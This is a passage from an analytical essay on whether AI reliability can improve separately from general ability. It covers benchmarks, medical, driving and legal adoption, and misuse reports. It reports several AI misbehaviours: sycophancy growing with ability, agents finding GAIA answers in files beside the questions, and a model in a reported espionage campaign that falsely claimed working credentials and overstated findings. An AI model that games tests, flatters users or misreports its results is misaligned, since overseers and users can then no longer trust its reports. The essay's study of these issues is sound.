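*Safetywashing* tried to settle such arguments with statistics. It started with each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. The researchers put the scores on the same scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. The researchers used each model's value on it as a general ability score, then checked how closely the models'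 rankings on various safety benchmarks matched their ranking on this score.

TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81 with general ability, while the ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. A high score on TruthfulQA therefore mostly meant that the model was generally capable. Sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer a user seems to want, grew worse as ability rose.

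The correlation between calibration and accuracy depended on how calibration was measured. The RMS calibration error compares stated confidence with actual accuracy at each level of confidence, squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in an answer and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20 with the RMS calibration error but about 0.96 with the Brier score. For image classifiers, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.99.

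This is because the Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term called refinement. Refinement is the average of *q*(1 − *q*) over the model's answers, where *q* is how often the model is right at the level of confidence it gave that answer. Flat and Split, the two models with 90 right answers out of 100, illustrate this, along with a third model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence.

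| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 90% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Flat | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Third model | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |

All three models are perfectly calibrated, so the differences in the last column come entirely from refinement. Most of the gap between the third model and the other two comes from accuracy, and when models vary widely in accuracy, its effect outweighs all other effects. *Safetywashing* therefore recommends the RMS error for comparing models.

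A measure that drops refinement, as recommended, is separate from ability, but it gives Flat and Split the same score. The two differ in discrimination, which is part of refinement and which a pharmacist can use to decide which doses to recheck.

### Accuracy and reliability in AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues provide newer data, and on agents instead of chat models. They propose twelve metrics in four groups:

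- Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same outcome each time, whether it takes the same kinds of action, whether it takes them in the same order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness covers how well the agent's accuracy holds up when a tool fails, when the format of its data changes and when a user rephrases the request.
- Predictability covers calibration, discrimination and the Brier score.
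- Safety covers how often the agent breaks its constraints and how serious the consequences are.

The first tests covered 14 models on two benchmarks. GAIA contains open-ended questions that often require browsing the web, and τ-bench simulates customer service. Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since extended the comparison to 15 agents and 24 months. The team added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models, and saw the same pattern. All the new models were clearly more accurate, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

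The team also corrected its formula for outcome consistency. The original gave a score of zero to any task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five looked as erratic as one that succeeded half the time. The corrected formula, (2*p* − 1)², gives the first agent 0.36. Agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file stored beside the question or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and the team prevented both.

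The tracker's leaderboard allows a rough repeat of the 2024 analysis, using accuracy on the two benchmarks as a proxy for general ability. For several scores, the table shows how closely the ranking of the 15 agents matches their ranking by accuracy.

| Score | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.90 |
| Overall reliability | 0.88 |
| Calibration | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.57 |
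| Discrimination | 0.42 |
| Robustness to rephrased requests | 0.15 |

With so few agents, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be chance. Even so, the second row complicates the headline finding. Reliability rises slowly, from 0.69 for the least accurate agent to 0.85 for the most accurate, but the agents rank in nearly the same order on reliability as on accuracy. This is partly because the tracker's overall reliability score, which matches the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, includes a measure tied to accuracy. In all 15 rows, the predictability score is identical to the Brier score, which *Safetywashing* found to be a stand-in for accuracy. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the top and bottom agents.

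Calibration looks much less separable from general ability here than it did in 2024. Princeton University takes its improvement as evidence that developers have worked on it deliberately. That may be partly true, but overconfidence could also explain the improvement. If every agent reported about 85% confidence on every answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink as accuracy rose toward 85%, even if no agent got better at judging when it was right. The leaderboard fits this explanation fairly well. Assuming that all the calibration error came from overconfidence, the scores imply that the least accurate agent, which is right 17% of the time, reported about 80% confidence on average, while the most accurate, which is right 80% of the time, reported nearly 100%.

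The most accurate agent also has one of the two lowest discrimination scores, 0.54, where random confidence would score 0.50. Its warnings are almost useless despite its high accuracy. Princeton University likewise finds that discrimination has stagnated, and in some cases worsened, as models have improved.

Outcome consistency forms a U shape when plotted against accuracy. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87, the least accurate scores 0.80, and the rest score between 0.55 and 0.73. This is partly because the definition counts an agent that always fails a task as perfectly consistent on it. The definition also helps explain why smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Researchers at Princeton University suggest that larger models also vary more from run to run because they have more ways to tackle a task.

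### Knowing when not to answer

The clearest evidence that part of reliability can vary independently of ability concerns abstention, or declining to answer when unsure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis built along the lines Kalai and colleagues recommend. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent drafted the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer without search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. A separate model grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

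The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and answering a question raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which it defines unusually, as wrong answers divided by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, not the chance that a given answer is false.

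When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By October 2026, when the company released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the best score was 54, from Gemini 4 Carbon, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These scores understate the improvement because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

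The published scores are enough to estimate how four models split their answers. The first two rows come from the original test and the last two from the newer version. The figures are rounded.

| | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
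| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

By this definition, a model can have a low hallucination rate and still be wrong as often as others when it answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but when it answered, it was wrong about as often. It abstained much more readily, but it also knew much less. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the newer version, and its 69% hallucination rate means that it usually guesses when it doesn't know, not that most of its answers are false.

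Which of the two newer models is better depends on how much harm an error does. Gemini 4 Carbon is better when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The mass mailer, whose errors cost a cent, would choose Fable 5.1 because it gives more right answers. A student checking facts for an essay might well prefer Gemini 4 Carbon. The dosing service could use neither, since even a 7% error rate is far more than it can tolerate.

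Models with similar knowledge also differ in how often they abstain. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the original questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the newer version, 4%, even though it answered considerably fewer questions correctly than the most knowledgeable models. Its overall score was no higher than Fable 5.1's, so it can't have answered more than about 48% correctly. Jackson and colleagues compared the original scores with a broad index of model ability and found that high ability did not reliably predict low hallucination. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with modest general ability, beat several newer and stronger ones.

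### Easy questions, every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests consistency on tasks that most people can do. Google DeepMind released the benchmark on November 24, 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related variants. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. A model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

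Of the 18 models tested, the top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Given four attempts and credit for any success, they solved every family. Under the strict rule, they passed only 85.8% on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

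These results are better than they first appear. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The top models did far better because their errors cluster in a few families, as METR's repeated runs of agents also suggested. Users, like the steady system's owner, can then learn which kinds of question not to give the model. Here those would mostly be questions about pictures, since Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image and 23% to miscounted objects. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

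The benchmark also exaggerates how often models fail at everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if the failure looked absurd.

On the exam, all 12 models that Kelly and colleagues chart could solve at least 98.5% of the families given several attempts, but their pass rates under the strict rule ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. This spread doesn't establish that consistency is separate from ability, because a test on which every model scores nearly 100% can't be used to rank their ability. The models with the lowest pass rates may be weaker in ways that don't show when they get four attempts at an easy question.

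### Errors that lead to more errors

Short questions don't test for another kind of failure, in which an early mistake leads to more mistakes later in a long answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in 11 open models from three families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For each model, he estimated how often claims at the start of a response lacked support, and how much that rate rose by the end. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen3 on one of his three benchmarks. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

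| Parameters | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% |

The largest model's error rate rises fastest in relative terms. In percentage points, the 8-billion model's rate rises most, by more than 20, against 17 for the largest model and nine for the smallest. These figures suggest that larger models generally start with a lower error rate, which then grows by a larger proportion as they write. They don't support Chakrabarti's broader conclusion that bigger models are less reliable, because the largest model is still the most accurate at the end of the response. The pattern also has an exception, since the 14-billion model deteriorated less than the 8-billion one on this benchmark. All 11 models are small compared with the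 leading commercial systems of late 2026.

He explains that a model assigns probabilities to possible next words, draws one and then treats it as fixed. If that word commits the model to a false claim, the model continues from text that includes the claim. In the Qwen3 models up to 8 billion parameters, a false claim raised the chance of a false next claim by 8% in the smallest model and 71% in the largest.

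To test whether this process causes the later errors, Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the one writing. At risky points he damped words on which the two models differed by an unusual amount, while keeping the average difference between the models the same. This cut later false claims by 35% to 74% in six models. A developer can therefore reduce hallucination without teaching the writing model new facts, but needs a stronger model to do it.

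The finding also means that a warning system that works on short factual questions may miss most of the errors in a long report. A model's uncertainty jumped at the first false claim but fell back almost at once, while the risk of further false claims persisted. A common detection method, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, gave a signal about 30% weaker for follow-on errors than for first errors, and there were nearly four times as many follow-on errors.

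### Which parts can improve on their own

Willingness to abstain is the part of reliability with the strongest case for being separable from general ability. It varies widely among models with equal knowledge, and a developer can change it by changing what training rewards. Calibration in the narrow sense is also separable, because a developer can adjust a model's stated confidence to match its record without changing any answers. But doing that to an overconfident model produces something like Flat, whose stated confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

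The tracker's most accurate agent shows that discrimination doesn't arrive automatically with ability. It is less certain that a developer could improve discrimination without also improving ability, because a model that can identify its doubtful answers can look them up or try again. If Split used a search engine on its 20 doubtful questions and got 15 right instead of ten, its accuracy would rise from 90% to 95%. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point in favor of well-calibrated models, which can use outside tools only when they need them. An agent that could identify its doubtful steps in the same way could catch a bad step before it ruined a long task.

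Consistent success is the part of reliability that is hardest to separate from general ability. A developer could make a model more consistent without changing its ability by making it fail the same tasks on every run. But most users want it to succeed on every run, which raises accuracy by definition. A model that passes every family in Humanity's First Exam must also get every attempt right. Tasks with many steps depend on this kind of reliability, whether the user is preparing a tax return or carrying out a break-in.

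These benchmarks score a model's answers and actions, not what people do with them or who benefits. Their designers chose tasks from ordinary life and work. Jackson and colleagues picked fields that together account for 44% of American wages, and Rabanser and colleagues tested for natural variation and accidental faults but not attacks. None of the benchmarks measures how long a model can keep up a false identity, or how often it sets off an alarm inside somebody else's network. Two models with the same scores could therefore differ a great deal in how useful they are to a criminal.

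## Legitimate use in practice: where errors block adoption

The pharmacist who can't use a model until it makes fewer errors is an invented example. If better reliability mostly helps legitimate users, errors must be keeping them from using AI for some real work. Whether errors have this effect varies between medicine, driving, law and software.

| | What an error can cost | Who can catch it in time | Have errors held back use? |
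|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and prescribing | Injury to a patient | A doctor who reviews the case | Yes, together with the law |
| Driving | A crash | Usually nobody | Yes, on some roads |
| Court filings | A fine, a lost case, other people's time | Anyone who looks up the citation | Not much |
| Code with good tests | Usually a few minutes | The tests | Not much |

### Why adoption might be slow

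In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where errors are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether they might commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, although more powerful methods exist.

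A major reason, they argue, is that developers can't test a complex model under every condition in which it will be used. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting the disease from the treatment.

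Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a "capability-reliability gap". A program can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Driverless cars have to learn partly on real roads, where safety limits how quickly developers can expand trials, and their development has taken more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor see a milder version of the problem in agents that book travel or answer customers. If they are right, laboratory research can supply only some of the reliability that adoption requires, and the rest has to come from use.

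*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a report for the New Lines Institute think tank, sets a stricter standard. Carchidi argues that complex models, even the most capable, offer no performance guarantees. He uses "guarantee" to mean that a system is reliable enough to run in the real world without regular human oversight. At a minimum, its outputs must be accurate and the same input must always produce the same output. He argues that language models have therefore spread mainly through work where failures do little damage. Since about 2023, organizations have had to rearrange their work around the models' flaws. Carchidi doubts that machine learning alone can solve the problem, and he wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

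Both arguments imply that errors are blocking a lot of valuable use. Carchidi wants a technical guarantee to unblock it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would expect institutions to take years to adapt even to a very good model.

### Medicine: ahead of doctors in simulations

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, already makes fewer errors than doctors in simulated cases. The company published its results in *Science* on October 22, 2026. The test used 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a second group of more ordinary cases from emergency departments. The system could ask for more information, order tests and revise its diagnosis as the evidence came in.

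EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the complex cases, while doctors were right on 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%. A separate study, which Semafor covered in *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), found a narrower gap. An OpenAI model was correct or nearly correct in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

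A success rate of 80% is far below the 99.95% that the imaginary dosing service needed to break even, but that calculation in effect compared the model with a pharmacist who never makes a mistake. If the alternative is a doctor who gets half the cases wrong, a model can err often and still leave patients better off. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO was wrong 20% of the time and the doctors 53%. Its average error would have to do more than 2.6 times as much harm as a doctor's to cancel its advantage. A high-stakes use therefore doesn't necessarily need near-perfect reliability, because the requirement also depends on how good the existing service is.

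The simulation doesn't establish that patients would do better in practice. As EconoTimes points out, Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and did not measure treatment or outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which patients will interact with the system, but it has given no start date.

### Medicine: prescriptions in Utah

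Utah has let AI closer to real treatment decisions. In January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose system renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It handles 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control, but no injectable or controlled drugs. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). Utah waived those requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration signaled that it didn't plan to intervene.

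Seven months later, doctors were still reviewing the system's work. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations, which implies that the second doctor agreed with the system in about two thirds of the cases they reviewed.

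In the other 28% of cases, the system referred the request to a doctor, which is a form of abstention. Doctors called 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more requests, which would save patients time but would probably also let more mistakes through.

These figures come from a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed. Taken at face value, they mean that about 3% of the renewals the system recommended satisfied neither doctor. That would be intolerable if each one risked a serious injury. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the program, lists no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. The reviewers also agreed with the system about as much as they agreed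 with one another, according to slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation.

Developers have to demonstrate a system's reliability as well as achieve it, and demonstrating it can take a long time. If Utah wanted 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one renewal in 2,000, it would need to see about 6,000 reviewed renewals in a row without a serious error, even if the system were perfect. This is one reason adoption can lag years behind a model's performance. Better warnings or fewer hallucinations won't remove the delay unless regulators accept evidence from elsewhere.

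Doctronic plans to have doctors check 10% of cases in a second phase and a random sample in a third. Checking 10% at random would let the state estimate how often the system fails, but about 90% of the wrong renewals would still reach patients without a doctor checking them first.

Some of the opposition has little to do with error rates. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board argued that every refill is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. It warned that patients who skip this review might spend months or years on outdated treatment. Even an error-free system would not resolve that objection if it only applied the renewal guidelines. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The state has since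 set up a joint working group with the board.

By October, Utah had four AI prescribing pilots. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026). The state had also authorized an AI system to issue first-time acne prescriptions, though doctors must still review every case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

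State officials have also asked the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. The companies behind them presumably think that their systems are good enough to try and that existing rules prevent them from doing so. This is limited evidence that law constrains adoption more than reliability does, because a company that expects to pay for only part of the harm from its errors will consider its system ready sooner than its patients would. The state has in fact had to update the terms of Doctronic's pilot to clarify who is liable.

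Utah's experience therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption better than Carchidi's demand for a guarantee. The state is moving in stages from review to sampling, and doctors don't give the same answer every time either.

### Driving: safe on average, banned from freeways

Waymo's robotaxis are a clearer exception to Carchidi's view that nobody can trust complex models without human supervision where failures cause harm. They carry passengers in 15 US cities. In Waymo's own safety analyses, its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

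Despite that record, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's cars from all highways in the state on November 11, 2026, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Waymo said the incidents at the construction site involved no collisions or injuries.

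Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Safety problems had now halted its freeway service in California twice in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, KQED reported in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

A good average is evidently not enough for a regulator. The DMV complained that the cars kept entering construction zones even after Waymo had taken corrective action. When a person misreads a road closure, other drivers usually don't repeat the mistake, but cars that share software may all make it until the company fixes the software. The fleet resembles the steady system that always fails the same task, and the DMV took the task away, as the owner of such a system might.

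Shared errors can also overwhelm the people who are supposed to catch them, because many can occur at once. Staff who can handle 100 problems over a day may not be able to handle 100 in the same minute. Carchidi cites a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, when a number of Waymo cars stopped in the street because the traffic signals were out. So many failures at once appear to have overwhelmed the company's remote staff.

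Unreliability is holding back freeway driving, a legitimate use of AI. This case gives unusually strong support to the claim that improving reliability favors legitimate users, because the missing reliability is so specific. Teaching a car to recognize a construction closure doesn't help anyone write a scam or break into a network, and neither does teaching a prescription system which drugs interact. Reliability work on one specialized system should therefore favor legitimate users far more than work that makes a general-purpose agent dependable at everything.

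### Law: errors that deterred few people

Lawyers and litigants have adopted AI despite its errors, and some have filed its output without checking it. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, tracks court decisions about such filings in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He mostly counts cases where a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material a model invented, usually citations to cases that don't exist.

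The best-known case involving citations invented by AI is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline in New York. The passenger's lawyers said they used ChatGPT for research because their subscription to a legal database gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on the false decisions. He punished them less for the original error than for failing to check the citations and then standing by them.

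The tracker has grown quickly. In late December 2025 it contained about 712 decisions, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By May 17, 2026, it had 1,455. By October 10 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026). The list grew by about five cases a day in 2026, both before and after May 17, compared with fewer than two decisions a day in 2025.

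These numbers can't show whether models have become more reliable in legal work. The tracker covers only people who were caught, some newly added cases may be older decisions, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Steady growth could mean that lawyers use AI much more but a smaller share of those uses goes wrong.

Specialized tools have not removed the problem. Legal research products that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those products may have improved since. One US state has also moved to require verification that the authorities cited in court filings exist.

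Lawyers' incentives partly explain why they don't look up citations, even though doing so is easy. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, and a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs two minutes to look up each one. Checking them all costs $300. If the only penalty for a false citation is a $5,000 fine, checking saves money on average only when the risk of a fine is above 6%. Real penalties include embarrassment and a damaged case, which should make checking worthwhile for most lawyers. But lawyers don't bear all the harm from their errors. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge, Linda Kevins, who warned that such errors waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court.

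People without lawyers account for three of the five earliest cases in the tracker. In one, a man representing himself before an Australian appeal court cited authorities that did not exist, and the court dismissed his appeal. Someone in that position may have no legal database and may not know how to read a case once they find it, so checking the model's output is much harder for them than for a lawyer. Without the model, they may also have no legal help at all.

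Errors therefore haven't blocked this use of AI, and greater reliability would mainly reduce the harm from existing use. Opponents and judges who never chose to use the model would benefit too.

### Work that already tolerates errors

Many legitimate uses need no more reliability than a scam email does. Someone who asks a model for 20 possible titles can ignore 19 bad ones. Someone who asks for a draft letter would read it before sending it anyway.

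Software with good automated tests is similar. Suppose a task would take a programmer three hours, and reviewing an AI agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. Trying the agent first saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than one time in nine. If tests reject bad attempts before the programmer sees them, the agent can fail even more often and still save time. The same calculation applies to a propagandist who reviews a model's drafts, and it gives a similarly low threshold.

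Tolerance for AI errors depends more on whether tests can catch them than on the subject. In programming, tests can catch a function that returns the wrong number, but they may miss a security hole, and they can't undo the deletion of a company's live database. Programmers therefore tolerate errors in some tasks but not others, and a company may let an agent write code long before it lets the agent run its servers.

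Medicine has the same mixture. The State of Utah lists four uses that already deliver value when done well: taking notes on patient visits, answering clinicians' questions using medical evidence, giving patients tailored information, and drafting paperwork. A clinician can review most of this output before it affects treatment. Patients who read health information at home have no clinician reviewing it for them, and Utah lists harm from AI misinformation among its risks.

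If so much work tolerates errors, unreliability can't fully explain why people don't use AI more. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but only for an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Use has grown since then, so the gap between these figures is more useful than the figures themselves. Reorganizing a job around a chatbot takes much longer than trying one.

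Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who only installed electric motors gained little. The large gains came after owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, retrained their workers and gave them more autonomy, and more dependable motors would not have made those changes for them.

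The adoption figures don't show why people use AI for few hours. It might make too many mistakes in the rest of their work, or they might not have changed their habits. These causes also overlap. A manager may keep a rule that a person must sign every document partly out of habit and partly because the last model made things up. Better reliability would remove the second reason, but the manager might still keep the rule out of habit.

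Narayanan and Kapoor also judged in 2025 that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, despite excellent results on self-contained coding problems. AI agents have become much more accurate since then, so that judgment no longer describes their abilities well. But the distinction between self-contained problems and real work still matters, because benchmarks measure performance on tasks that someone has already specified and can already check, and errors matter least in those tasks.

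### When better models make people careless

Human review makes an unreliable model usable only as long as people keep reviewing. John D. Cook, a mathematician, argues that moderately reliable systems can be the most dangerous. When satellite navigation was poor, drivers treated its directions as suggestions. It became more dangerous when it improved enough for drivers to trust it blindly, and less dangerous again when it became very good.

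The share of answers that are wrong and get past the reviewer is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses. In this invented example, the reviewer pays less attention as the model improves.

| Model's accuracy | Errors the reviewer catches | Errors that get through, per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 40 |
| 95% | 80% | 100 |
| 99% | 30% | 70 |
| 99.9% | none | 10 |

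From the first row to the second, the model's error rate falls to a quarter of what it was, but the reviewer misses ten times as large a share of the errors, so more harm gets through. In general, an improvement increases harm when the share of missed errors grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. The final model is safer than all the others even though nobody checks it, but a developer who stops at 95% or 99% leaves the service more dangerous than it was at 80%.

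Cook adds that AI's failures become stranger as they become rarer. People know from experience how other people make mistakes, but that experience is a poor guide to the mistakes of a program that can take a stop sign for a frog because of a small sticker. A reviewer who looks for the kinds of mistakes people make may miss these stranger ones.

This weakens the claim when reliability is in a middle range. When the model improves, a hospital that depends on alert reviewers may lose more through their inattention than it gains in accuracy, while a mass mailer who never reviewed the emails loses nothing. Well-placed warnings could help by directing reviewers' remaining attention to doubtful answers, but they could make matters worse if reviewers stop reading answers that carry no warning.

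The court cases are evidence of overreliance, but they don't fit Cook's pattern neatly. The lawyers in *Mata* trusted a 2023 model that made frequent errors, apparently because its text was fluent and confident. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. If people already fail to check unreliable models, they have less vigilance to lose when the models improve, so the dip in safety will be smaller.

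Overreliance also makes it harder to measure how reliable a system is. In Utah, doctors agreed with 91% of Doctronic's recommended renewals. That could mean the recommendations were good, or that doctors who saw a plausible recommendation tended to approve it. To separate the two, Utah could add some deliberately wrong recommendations to the review queue and count how many the doctors catch. Microsoft's planned hospital study will instead compare MAI-DxO's assessments with evaluations that physicians make independently, so agreement can't come from doctors deferring to the system.

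## Case reports of misuse: what model errors cost the operators

Court decisions and hospital pilots publicly record what goes wrong when legitimate users rely on AI. Most of what is known about malicious users comes from AI companies, which investigate suspicious accounts, ban them and publish some of the cases. If malicious users can tolerate errors, model mistakes should have done these operators little harm. That seems broadly true in fraud, but errors did hinder the operators in the best-documented espionage case, because the model repeatedly produced false reports of success.

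### Reading threat reports

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes three questions for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system: whether it can do the harmful task at all, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. The second question covers reliability as well as cost and ease of use. An expert might get a model to write one working piece of malware, but a criminal has little reason to adopt a model that is expensive, erratic and no better than existing tools.

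Threat reports help show what happens in practice, which is useful because predictions of misuse are often wrong. According to Goldstein and Sastry, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

But investigators miss many cases, and those may differ systematically from the ones they find. Suppose 100 groups try to use a model for break-ins, 80 fail within a week because of the model's errors, and the company catches and describes five of the other 20. All five reports would be about groups that coped with errors, even though errors stopped most of the attempts.

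Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Each company sees only how its own models are used, but operators may use several companies' models at different points in their work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). No company can monitor models that people download and run themselves.

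Companies usually don't know what an operator would have achieved without AI. Anthropic tries to judge this from an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group.

### An espionage campaign with false findings

The clearest evidence that errors hinder attackers comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its model, Claude, to try to break into the networks of about 30 organizations, including major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. In the ten days after detecting the group, it banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organizations.

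People chose the targets and made the main decisions, while the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic gives two examples of how the time was divided between the people and the model.

| Stage | Model's work | Human review and approval |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

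If longer runs got longer reviews, human review took about 3% to 6% as long as the model's runs.

The model frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result carefully. Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

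This put the operators in the same position as the pharmacist. A model that reported its results truthfully, or flagged the doubtful ones, would have saved them work. The strong form of the claim, that malicious users already have all the reliability they need, doesn't fit this case.

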